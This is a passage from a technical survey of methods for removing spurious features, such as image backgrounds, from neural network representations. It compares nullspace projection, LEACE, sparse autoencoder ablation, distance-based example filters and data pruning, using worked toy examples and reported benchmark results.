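### One direction at a time

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the spurious feature from the representation x, then removes the direction that the classifier used:

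x → x − (wᵀx / ‖w‖²) w.

The old classifier now gives every input the same score. A new one can often still beat chance, because several directions may each carry part of the information. The method therefore repeats both steps until linear classifiers no longer beat chance.

For a binary feature, each round of projection removes one dimension. According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), the vectors shrink with each projection and would eventually reach zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single projection based on the two groups' means. The single projection made gender about as hard to predict linearly from word vectors, and it changed other relations between words less. The 35 rounds scored better on WEAT, a test of bias in word vectors.

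A deeper problem is that repeated projection can remove the class along with the background, as the cow and camel data show. Let c be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, let z be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and suppose the representation is the pair (c, z). The first classifier can predict the background from z alone, so the first projection removes z and leaves c, which is the ideal result. But c matches the background in 90 of the 100 images, so a second classifier still predicts the background with 90% accuracy. The second projection then removes c too, leaving no information about the animal or the background.

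### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a formula. It uses the fact that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess at the spurious feature, under any convex loss, if and only if every value of the feature has the same average representation. In the animal data, the grass images and the sand images would need the same average representation. Having equal averages is also equivalent to having zero covariance between the feature and every coordinate of the representation.

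One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average score over the grass images equals its score at their mean. Under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing the scores within each group with their average never raises the average loss. If the grass and sand images have the same mean, this replacement gives every image the same score, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

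Many linear maps make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least on average, in squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean representation and W is the whitening map, Σ^(−1/2). P projects the whitened representation onto the direction in which it covaries with the spurious feature, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that varies with the feature. For a binary feature, it removes a single direction.

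The guarantee covers linear predictors on the data used to fit the eraser. A later nonlinear layer may still recover the feature, so *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies erasure to every layer of a language model in turn.

### What LEACE leaves of the cows and camels

The covariances of c and z with the background are 0.8 and 1. Applying the formula to (c, z) gives (c − 0.8z, 0).

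| | Images | Shape (c) | After erasure (c − 0.8z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cow on sand | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Camel on sand | 45 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Camel on grass | 5 | −1 | −1.8 |

The average score over the grass images is (45 × 0.2 − 5 × 1.8)/50 = 0, and the average over the sand images is also zero, so the guarantee holds. A threshold at zero still classifies all four groups correctly. But the margin, the distance from that threshold, is 0.2 for the two large groups and 1.8 for the two small ones, so the output still depends on the background, now in the opposite direction. This same score brought the linear version of the HSIC penalty to zero.

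The small margin matters when the network's measurement of shape is noisy. Suppose the shape coordinate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Before erasure, a classifier that used this coordinate would almost never be wrong. After erasure, it would misclassify 16% of the cows on grass and almost none of the cows on sand, so the majority groups would now have the highest error rates.

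The erased score also still contains information about the background. Its value is different in each of the four groups, so a nonlinear classifier can recover the background exactly. Even the simple rule "grass if the score is positive" is right for 90 of the 100 images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about average convex loss and not the number of errors, but it does limit how useful the theorem is. In new data with 25 images per group, the erased score has a correlation of −0.62 with the background, because the eraser still corrects for a correlation that the new data doesn't have.

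A better linear eraser would not help, because requiring zero covariance with the background rules out the perfect shape classifier. A score αc + βz has a covariance of 0.8α + β with the background, which is zero only for multiples of c − 0.8z, whereas the perfect shape classifier uses c alone. Requiring full independence from a biased network also rules out this classifier.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a binary label and a binary feature are associated, no representation can hide the feature from linear predictors both overall and among examples with the same label, unless it also loses its linear signal about the label. For example, suppose a score averages m for cows and −m for camels, and within each species it averages the same on grass as on sand. If grass images are 90% cows and sand images are 90% camels, the score averages 0.9m − 0.1m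 = 0.8m on grass and −0.8m on sand. Hiding the background overall requires these averages to be equal, which is possible only if m is zero and the score no longer differs on average between cows and camels.

Task-Conditional LEACE removes only the differences that remain within each label, rather than hiding the feature overall. Cows on grass and cows on sand differ only in z, so in the animal data it removes z and keeps the shape. Fitting ordinary LEACE to the reweighted images, where each exception counts nine times as much, has the same effect because c and z are then uncorrelated. Both methods need labels for the species and the background, and some exceptions in the data.

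He and colleagues study erasure for privacy, but the same mathematics applies to spurious features. They tested four image networks on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. In every network, the attribute erased by LEACE remained detectable among images with the same label. An overall test differed more from a test within each label when the attribute and label were more strongly associated. They also tested chest X-rays, where the label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the erased attribute was the presence of a chest tube. A predictor given only the erased representations did worse at detecting tubes than the diagnosis alone would have done, so the erasure appeared to have worked, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A linear classifier lost diagnostic accuracy after LEACE. The conditional version recovered most of that loss, and its leakage within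 each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

### When the representation is entangled

In the pair (c, z), each feature has its own coordinate. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined how far this is true of real networks. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They knew as much about the spurious feature as anyone could, because they had the background label of every training image and a mask showing which pixels belonged to the bird.

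They first tried deleting neurons. They scored each neuron by its response to the bird's pixels minus its response to the background pixels, then trained a linear classifier on only the highest-scoring neurons. With ResNet-50, a common image network, keeping 100 of the 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The benefit vanished when they randomly rotated the representation before selecting neurons, so some neurons in this network specialise in birds or backgrounds. But a large gap remained, and with DINOv2, a newer network, selecting neurons this way made the results worse, probably because most of its neurons respond to both birds and backgrounds.

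Since a linear classifier could predict both the bird and the background well, Darbinyan and colleagues guessed that the mixing was linear and that a linear map could undo it. They trained a linear autoencoder, which maps the representation x to a code and then reconstructs x from the code. The code has a part x_L for the label, a part x_B for the background and a part for everything else. The loss is

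CE(label) + CE + 10‖x̂ − x‖ + 50 · HSIC(x_L, x_B),

where the CE terms are the classification losses of predicting each feature from its own part, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the last term penalises dependence between the two parts. In the original images, where bird and background are correlated, this last term would punish the correct answer, so they repeated the rarer images until all four groups were the same size.

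The table gives accuracy in per cent for linear classifiers on ResNet-50.

| Input to the classifier | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| 100 neurons that respond most to the bird | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| Label part of the code | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| 20 main directions of the label part | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| Full representation, balanced backgrounds | 92.3 | 82.9 |

The last row is their estimate of the best achievable result, from classifiers trained on test images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds. The autoencoder comes within about a point of that estimate, less than the estimate's uncertainty. Keeping only the 20 directions with the most variance helped only within the label part. In the original representation it lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because the highest-variance directions there include the background.

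This supports the guess that the mixing is largely linear in ResNet-50. It's weaker evidence that the autoencoder works as a remedy, because the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the same balanced images without the autoencoder. The last row suggests that balancing alone might produce much of the gain.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the features without labels. In the standard form, which Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use as their starting point, it turns the representation x into a longer list of numbers f, called latents, and reconstructs x from them:

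f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|,

so the SAE has to reproduce x while keeping the latents small, and most of them end up at zero. The L1 penalty also makes the active latents too small, just as the lasso shrinks core coefficients. Newer versions therefore drop the penalty and simply keep the strongest latents. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

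This approach assumes that x is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and that few features are present at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial data that meet both assumptions, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 present at a time. Without sparsity, 768 numbers could not determine 16,384 strengths. The features in this data correlate with each other, and some occur only together with a more general one. None of the SAE designs tested recovered the features perfectly, even though the data met both assumptions.

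To remove a spurious feature, we find the latents that respond to it and ablate them, which means setting them to zero before reconstructing x. For each latent, this subtracts its activation fⱼ times its direction from the reconstruction. The reconstruction doesn't change for inputs on which these latents are inactive.

Suppose an SAE had one latent each for cow, camel, grass and sand. Setting the grass and sand latents to zero would give every cow the same score, whatever the background. Shape would still predict the background in 90 of the 100 images, which LEACE is designed to prevent but ablation is not. Ablation can therefore avoid the reversed dependence in the margin example if the latents are pure.

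### Testing removal with biographies

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs in language models, includes a test called Spurious Correlation Removal. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this test using professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The tester keeps only, for example, male professors and female nurses, and trains a classifier to tell the professions apart. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this subset, so the classifier can rely on it and reweighting could not help. The tester then trains a second classifier to predict gender, uses it to find the latents that carry gender information, and sets the top ones to zero. The score measures how much of the bias this removes.

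Brzozowski and Chung report recent results on this test for aligned training, a method that requires the direction a latent reads from the representation and the direction it writes back to have an inner product of one. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, aligned training beat standard training at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, standard training was slightly ahead with up to about 110 active latents, and aligned training was ahead with more.

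These differences are hard to interpret because the test may be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 10 latents zeroed, the average score was 0.174, and the scores of two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.031 to show a real difference. With 500 latents zeroed, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086. At 500 latents, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

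Chanin then used the artificial data, where the true features are known, to check whether SAEs that recovered those features better also scored higher on the test. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 when the test removed 10 latents, −0.15 at 100 and −0.64 at 500. He also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and at 10 latents it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that a perfect SAE has a single latent for the spurious feature, so removing 10 latents also removes nine others. On other versions of the artificial data, the correlation at 10 latents ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10, though each version had only one random seed. Chanin recommends not using the test at all.

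That is an objection to using the test to rank SAEs, but it doesn't show that ablation fails to remove spurious features. Measuring a classifier's worst-group accuracy before and after ablation is a more direct check.

### Fifty labelled images

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented such a check in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* in April 2026. They train an SAE without labels on the activations just before a classifier's last layer. They then use a small labelled set to calculate how strongly each latent correlates with the presence of the spurious feature, and set the most correlated 1% of latents to zero. The classifier is unchanged and receives the edited reconstruction.

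They tested this on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a set of skin tumour photographs. Half of the benign tumours in ISIC appear with a coloured bandage, compared with 0.5% of the malignant ones, so the worst group is malignant tumours with bandages. They compared the method with last-layer retraining and with subsampling, which trains on groups of equal size. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with 25 labelled images per group. AlexNet is an older, simpler image network than ResNet-50.

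| Method | ISIC, ResNet-50 | ISIC, AlexNet | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.5 | 38.6 | 67.9 | 20.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 20.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| Subsampling | 27.7 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 53.1 |
| Ablation, two groups (50 labels) | 74.3 | 51.6 | 81.8 | 45.6 |
| Ablation, four groups (100 labels) | 74.9 | 52.8 | 83.3 | 41.2 |

With ResNet-50, 50 labels were enough for ablation to produce a large improvement, and more labels hardly changed the result. Retraining needed 200 images per group to come close to ablation on ISIC, but had caught up by 100 on Waterbirds. With AlexNet, ablation was only slightly ahead on ISIC and well behind on Waterbirds, and at 200 images per group both alternatives beat it on both datasets. The test sets have 100 images per group, so sampling error alone is around four or five points.

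The version with 50 labels uses images from only one class, such as benign tumours with and without bandages. The label doesn't vary within one class, so a latent can't correlate with the bandage merely because it detects benign tumours. Erasing within each label relies on the same principle, and the balanced set of four groups also prevents this correlation.

Accuracy barely changed as Ahsan and colleagues increased the share of latents they removed from a few per cent to about 70%. They take this as a sign that the spurious and core signals are well separated. It might also mean that the core signal is spread over many latents and survives the loss of most of them.

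### When one latent holds two features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work least well on correlated features, and a spurious feature is usually correlated with a core one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE with the wrong L0 merges correlated features into the same latent.

As an extreme case, suppose each image is the sum of an animal direction and a background direction, the four directions are at right angles and of length one, and the SAE has four latents. If two latents can be active at once, one each for cow, camel, grass and sand reproduces every image exactly. If only one can be active, those latents lose either the animal or the background in every image, whereas one latent for each animal-background pair still reproduces everything. Removing the two latents for pairs that include grass would then delete the animal from every picture taken on grass.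 An L1 penalty also favors pair latents, even when any number of latents can be active, because the penalty is 2λ for two separate latents at strength 1 and 1.41λ for one pair latent.

Real representations contain far too many combinations of features for each combination to have its own latent, so latents mix features only partially. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the data had five features, two of them present on average, and the fifth was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and during training the latents for the other four features each took on some of the fifth. When the correlation was negative, those latents took on a negative amount of it.

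The training objective causes this mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited an SAE to five active latents (an L0 of 5) on data with 50 features, 11 of them present on average. Training found mixed directions that gave a lower reconstruction error than the correct ones, 2.73 compared with 4.88. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution isn't a local minimum, so more training won't recover it. Raising L0 late in training didn't fully repair the latents either. An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct.

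Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the latents' directions overlap. Their measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs, was lowest at the true L0 in artificial data. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one. In the Gemma and Llama models they tested, small sets of latents predicted known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and using one of them to remove a spurious feature may also remove part of a core feature.

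### Does a latent's score predict the effect of removing it?

Even a pure latent may be the wrong one to remove. Ahsan and colleagues choose latents by their correlation with the spurious feature, and the biography test uses a trained classifier. These methods show which latents carry information about the feature, but not whether the network's output depends on them.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe a representation that holds two identical copies of a number, of which the network uses only the second. Regressing the output on the first copy gives a slope of 1, but changing the first copy has no effect. Ordinary data can't reveal this, because the copies never differ. The paper proves more generally that scores based on activations and outputs don't determine the effect of an edit that moves the representation in a direction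 in which the data don't vary.

The gradient of the output does contain this information. Write F for the output, h for the representation and Δ(h) for the change that an edit makes. The predicted effect is the average of

Δ(h)ᵀ∇F(h),

and it takes one backward pass through the network per input. Guo and colleagues compared this with predictions from linear regression in four language models. Among ablations that changed the output at all, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases and the regression in 17–35%. The regression's figures are below chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last word position, and many of the latents were never active there.

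The choice of latents also changed. For every model and task, sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on held-out inputs than sets chosen by correlation. The tasks were things like recalling capitals and doing simple sums, so this is indirect evidence about spurious features. Removing a core feature also has a large effect, so effect size alone can't identify a spurious one. To remove a background, we need latents that respond to the background among images with the same label and also affect the output.

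A more basic failure is that a latent may never be active when its feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial network and matched latents to true features by the direction they write. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were inactive whenever their feature was present, so removing them did nothing. The same was true of 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE and 1 of 7 in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, though seven latents are too few to estimate a rate.

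The failures that remained after good training came from features that lie in opposite directions, such as grass (z = +1) and sand (z = −1). The usual matching score ignores the sign, so a latent for grass also counts as a perfect match for sand. But a latent's activation can't be negative, so the grass latent is already zero on sand, and setting it to zero removes grass but not sand.

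## How do filters based on distances between representations work, and when do they beat feature-level methods?

Erasing a background requires labels for it, or at least a latent that responds to it. Filters based on representation distance are meant to work without either, using only the positions of the training examples in a trained network's representation space.

To build a distance-based filter, we train a network in the standard way and record its representation of every training image. We then measure how far each image lies from a reference, such as the centre of its class, its nearest neighbours, the centre of a cluster or the boundary between two classes. We use these distances to drop images, change their weights, or sort them into guessed groups that we then balance. In the animal data, we hope the 10 exceptions stand out, because a network that relies on the background should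 place a cow on sand close to the camels.

### Exceptions lie nearer to the wrong class

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, turned this idea into a test. For a representation x, let C_own be the average representation of its class and C_other the nearest average of another class. The relative distance is

d(x) = ‖x − C_own‖² − ‖x − C_other‖²,

which is positive when x lies nearer to the other class. Li and colleagues take this dispersion within a class as a sign of a strong spurious feature.

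They prove that the test works in a simple model. The representation has a core coordinate of strength 1, a spurious coordinate of strength B and some noise. The two features agree in a share λ of the examples. The sign of d(x) then separates the exceptions from the ordinary examples exactly if

(2λ − 1)² B⁴ > 1.

For the animals, λ is 0.9, so B must exceed 1.12. Suppose B is 2. With the background coordinate first, the cows' centre lies at (1.6, 1) and the camels' centre at (−1.6, −1). A cow on sand lies at (−2, 1), so its squared distance is 12.96 from the cows' centre and 4.16 from the camels', and the test flags it. If shape and background had the same strength (B = 1), every cow would lie nearer to the cows' centre and the test would find nothing. A weaker correlation also makes detection harder, since B must exceed 2.24 when λ is 0.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weak biases limit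 their method.

After the test, they remove the spurious feature from the representation, which makes this a combination of a filter and a feature-level method. They average the flagged cows and the unflagged cows separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages. In the example, the midpoint of (−2, 1) and (2, 1) is (0, 1), which no longer contains the background. They then learn a transformation

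t(x) = w(x − b) + b,

with a separate w and b for each channel, or coordinate, of the representation. Training brings every image as close as possible to the midpoint for its class. In the simple model, the best w is 0 for the background and 1 for the shape.

Scaling channels individually works only if the two features occupy different channels. When a channel mixes shape and background, a smaller w weakens both. Darbinyan and colleagues found some specialised neurons in ResNet-50 but mostly mixed ones in DINOv2, so the result could depend on the network. But Li and colleagues also tested a different architecture, a small vision transformer, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 67.1% to 89.1%.

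The last step trains a new classifier on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images. A flagged image qualifies only if the transformation moves it closer to its labelled class. This condition probably excludes many labelling errors, because a camel labelled "cow" also lies near the camels, but removing the background doesn't bring it closer to the cows.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and its spurious features are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. CheXpert contains chest X-rays. Unlike the other methods, Group DRO uses group labels for training.

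| | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Li and colleagues | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 68.1 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 69.9 |
| CheXpert | 31.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

The method averages 82.0% over the first four datasets, the same as group DRO. Without CivilComments, group DRO leads by 86.0% to 82.8%. The method also lowers average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.7% on CelebA and from 89.8% to 81.9% on CheXpert.

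Li and colleagues ran a control experiment that supports the distance test. When they replaced the two guessed groups with random images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 74.0%. They also swapped the features' roles in CelebA, making gender the label and hair colour the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 90.6% to 92.4%, although the method had no information about which feature was spurious.

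### Clustering the uncertain images

A filter can also measure distance from the boundary between the classes. A classifier's logit, its raw score for a class, is proportional to a representation's distance from the boundary where that score is zero. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O’Mahony, Nikolov and O’Sullivan (2024) look for exceptions among the images with logits near zero.

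The first experiment used artificial pictures of squares, ovals and hearts, where each shape usually appeared in its own part of the image. The six pictures with the highest logits for "square" were all large squares, and their positions didn't reveal the bias. Of six randomly chosen pictures with logits near zero, three showed other shapes in the place where squares usually appeared. Such small samples are only an illustration, but they suggest why looking at the examples the model is most confident about can miss a spurious feature.

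MID keeps the mid-range images for each class and uses a captioning model to remove those with doubtful labels. It then groups the remaining representations with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and updates the centres until they stop moving. A person inspects the clusters and raises k until they see a pattern. With three clusters on CelebA, one contained people with hair between blond and brown, and another contained images with oddities such as poor lighting. The third contained blond people with masculine features, which exposed the spurious link between hair colour and gender. Finally, MID refits the classifier's last layer on balanced data from the clusters.

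Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 0.8 and 4.5 points. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters all the images, reached worst-group accuracies of 76.2% and 53.7%. Only about 1% of the CelebA training images show blond men, and O'Mahony and colleagues could not find clusters that matched the spurious pattern in the full dataset. Discarding the confident images first makes the rare group a larger share of the remaining images. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this step, because GEORGE also trains its final classifier differently.

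MID doesn't require group labels, but it requires someone who can recognise a spurious pattern by looking at it. This is easier with hair and gender than with subtle differences between X-ray machines.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses clusters without discarding any images. It looks for a subnetwork, the trained network with some weights removed, whose representation breaks up the clusters that spurious features create. Its loss pulls together images with the same label from different clusters and pushes apart images in the same cluster, whatever their labels. In the animal data, this would pull cows on grass towards cows on sand and push them away from camels on grass. On CelebA, it worked best with 40% to 50% of the weights removed, and accuracy collapsed beyond 70%. The method uses distances to guide training, but it changes the network itself, as Sparse IRM does.

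### Ranking images by a feature that people have checked

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) also selects examples by their representations, but people first decide which neurons are spurious. It uses a network with adversarial training, which makes the network resist small deliberate changes to an image and makes its neurons easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, people looked at the five most important neurons and marked each as core or spurious. The label depends on the class, so a neuron that responds to flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. People marked 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs as spurious, across 357 classes.

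The spuriosity of an image x in class c is the average standardised activation of that class's spurious neurons,

(1/|S(c)|) Σ_(i∈S(c)) (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where S(c) is the set of spurious neurons, rᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. This is a position along a known direction and not a distance in the full representation. The rankings are therefore a filter with a feature detector inside.

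All 89 networks that Wang and colleagues tested had accuracy 10 to 30 points lower on the low-ranking images than on the high-ranking ones. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large across classes as across networks, and networks tended to fail on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. This suggests that the training data determine reliance on spurious features more than the training method does, at least among networks that learned from ImageNet.

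To reduce the gap, they refitted the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranking images from each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Refitting on 100 random images per class or on images the network had misclassified didn't close the gap. One weakness of the evaluation is that they used the same neurons to choose the training images and to define the test. If people had overlooked a spurious feature, neither the ranking nor the gap would reveal it.

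In 15.7% of the classes, the networks did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower for high-ranking images, which often showed a whole car. In the five classes with the most extreme reversals, 80% of the high-ranking images contained more than one object, compared with 8% of the low-ranking ones. A rule that keeps only low-ranking images would remove many images with ambiguous labels from these classes, along with the spurious feature.

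### When ordinary words move next to emotional ones

In text, distances can identify spurious features as well as spurious examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) compares a word's nearest neighbours before and after training on a biased dataset. The researchers selected Amazon reviews so that "book" was associated with positive reviews and "movie" with negative ones, then trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify their sentiment. The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before training, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards.

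The paper measures this with a spurious score, which is the average change in predicted class probability for the 100 nearest neighbours of a word. For "movie", the score was 67.4 in the biased data and 0.09 in unbiased data. For "film", which had no artificial bias, the score was 0.03 in both. On three natural datasets, human judges agreed that 50% to 60% of the ten highest-scoring words were spurious, so the score is useful for suggesting candidates but not for removing words automatically.

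The remedy keeps every example and restricts how far training can move the representation. One version penalises changes to the network's weights. Another, called prompt-tuning, freezes the network and learns only a set of artificial input vectors. The researchers compared these with last-layer retraining, the only method that had unbiased data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The biased test set has the same bias as the training data. In the robust test set, every text contains a spurious word but the bias is absent. Jigsaw consists of online comments, and in its biased version the word "people" is a sign of toxicity.

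| Method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Last-layer retraining, all unbiased data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard training on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

Preventing word representations from moving during training worked at least as well as retraining the last layer afterwards on better-chosen examples. Last-layer retraining assumes that the core features are still intact in the representation, which may no longer be true if the network represents "movie" as similar to insults. Preventing movement assumes that the original language model doesn't already contain the same bias.

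### Should the hardest examples stay or go?

The filters so far are designed to find the exceptions and give them more influence. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, do the reverse in some datasets and remove the hardest examples. They measure difficulty early in training by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, ‖p − y‖. Their method is closely related to the filters above, but it uses distance in the output rather than in the representation.

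These filters target weak spurious signals. In one experiment, researchers drew a line through 100 of the 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, then added the line to every test image of a second class. The network assigned almost none of those test images to the first class when the 100 training images were the easiest of their class, but almost all of them when the 100 were the hardest. In both cases, the line appeared in 0.2% of the training set.

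The push calculation from the cow example helps explain this. An image that the network already classifies with 99% confidence from its shape pushes the network towards the line with a strength of 0.01, while an image classified with only 50% confidence pushes with a strength of 0.5. A hundred easy images therefore push about as hard as two difficult ones. In the experiment, networks picked up the line from the easy images in the first few passes through the data but later stopped relying on it.

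The same test gave a less clear-cut result on MultiNLI. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the word, 55.2% when it was added to the easiest examples and 1.0% when it was added to the hardest. They conclude that easy examples don't contribute to spurious correlations, but adding the word to those examples still lowered accuracy by 12 points.

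They then used CelebA to predict gender, with glasses as the spurious feature. In the training data, some men wore glasses but no women did. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing up to 97% of the easiest had no benefit. For cases where it isn't known who wears glasses, they removed the hardest examples of each class instead, which also helped. The paper gives the share of men with glasses as 10% in one place and 50% in another, so it isn't clear how weak the spurious signal was.

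Most of the other methods fail in this setting because the data contains no women with glasses, so there are no exceptions to filter for or upweight. Pruning removes the examples that pushed the network strongly toward using the glasses, but the two features are still dependent, since everyone with glasses in the remaining data is a man.

The same rule would be harmful if the spurious signal were strong. For a network that relies on grass and sand, the 10 exceptions are the hardest examples. Removing the hardest 10% of cows and the hardest 10% of camels would delete all of them, leaving 90 images in which animal and background are perfectly correlated. For strong signals, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels and prune only among the examples that contain the spurious feature. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds, the highest in their comparison of trained methods,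 and 75.9% on MultiNLI, below the 77.7% of group DRO.

So the best treatment of a hard example depends on how strong the spurious signal is. Just Train Twice gives hard examples more weight, and pruning deletes them. In their tests, Mulchandani and Kim could check whether images with the spurious feature were mostly easy or spread over all levels of difficulty. Someone without labels can't check this, and choosing the wrong treatment would make the bias worse.

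Other work also casts doubt on using difficulty to select examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* finds that common selection scores depend largely on spurious features, so they are inaccurate measures of how hard the core features are. It scores core and spurious features separately, and reports better results than competing methods with as little as 10% of the training data. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing pruning methods, which aim to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers.

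A filter that drops examples also has to act before training, unless at least part of the network is retrained afterward. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had already learned a rare spurious pattern and were then trained without the examples that contained it for 70 more passes through the data, as many as in the original training. Their reliance on the pattern stayed about the same on all three datasets.

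### How large a shift can distance detect?

The following calculation is not from any of these papers. Suppose a representation has 512 coordinates, each with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. For two cows on grass that differ only in this noise, the squared distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. If one cow is instead on sand, and sand shifts k coordinates by 3 each, the average squared distance rises by 9k, or 9k/64 standard deviations.

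If we know which coordinates shift, we can project both cows' representations onto the direction of the shift and ignore the noise in other directions. The projections then differ by 3√k on average, with a standard deviation of √2.

| Coordinates that shift | Change in squared distance (standard deviations) | Difference along the known direction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
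| 16 | 2.25 | 8.5 |
| 64 | 9 | 17 |

Distance from a fixed class centre is less noisy than distance from another cow. With a shift in one coordinate, the figures become 0.28 for distance and 3 for the known direction. With a shift in 64 coordinates, they become 18 and 24. A distance rule still barely detects the one-coordinate shift, which is easy to detect if the direction is known. Distance is enough to detect the 64-coordinate shift without knowing the direction.

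When exceptions are rare, a filter produces many false alarms even with a moderate shift. With 16 shifted coordinates, a threshold one standard deviation above the average would catch roughly 9 of the 10 exceptions but also flag about 14 of the 90 ordinary images.

Distance works better in the lower rows because the total shift is longer, not because it covers more coordinates. A shift of 3 in each of 64 coordinates has a total length of 24, eight times the length in the first row. If each coordinate shifted by only 0.375, the total length would be 3 again, and the squared distance would again change by only 0.14 standard deviations. The spurious signal is also still concentrated, because a shift that moves 64 coordinates together is a single direction. With labels for the background, linear erasure could remove it in one step.

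A distance rule has a clearer advantage when there are many spurious directions. Suppose the exceptions include cows on 64 kinds of background, such as sand, snow and barns, and each kind shifts the representation by 24 in its own direction. A distance rule detects every kind equally well, at 9 standard deviations. Erasure needs labels for all 64 kinds and has to remove up to 64 directions, which increases the risk of removing part of the core signal. But the distance rule would also flag a cow that looks unusual for another reason, such as one lying on its side, and deleting that image would remove information about cows.

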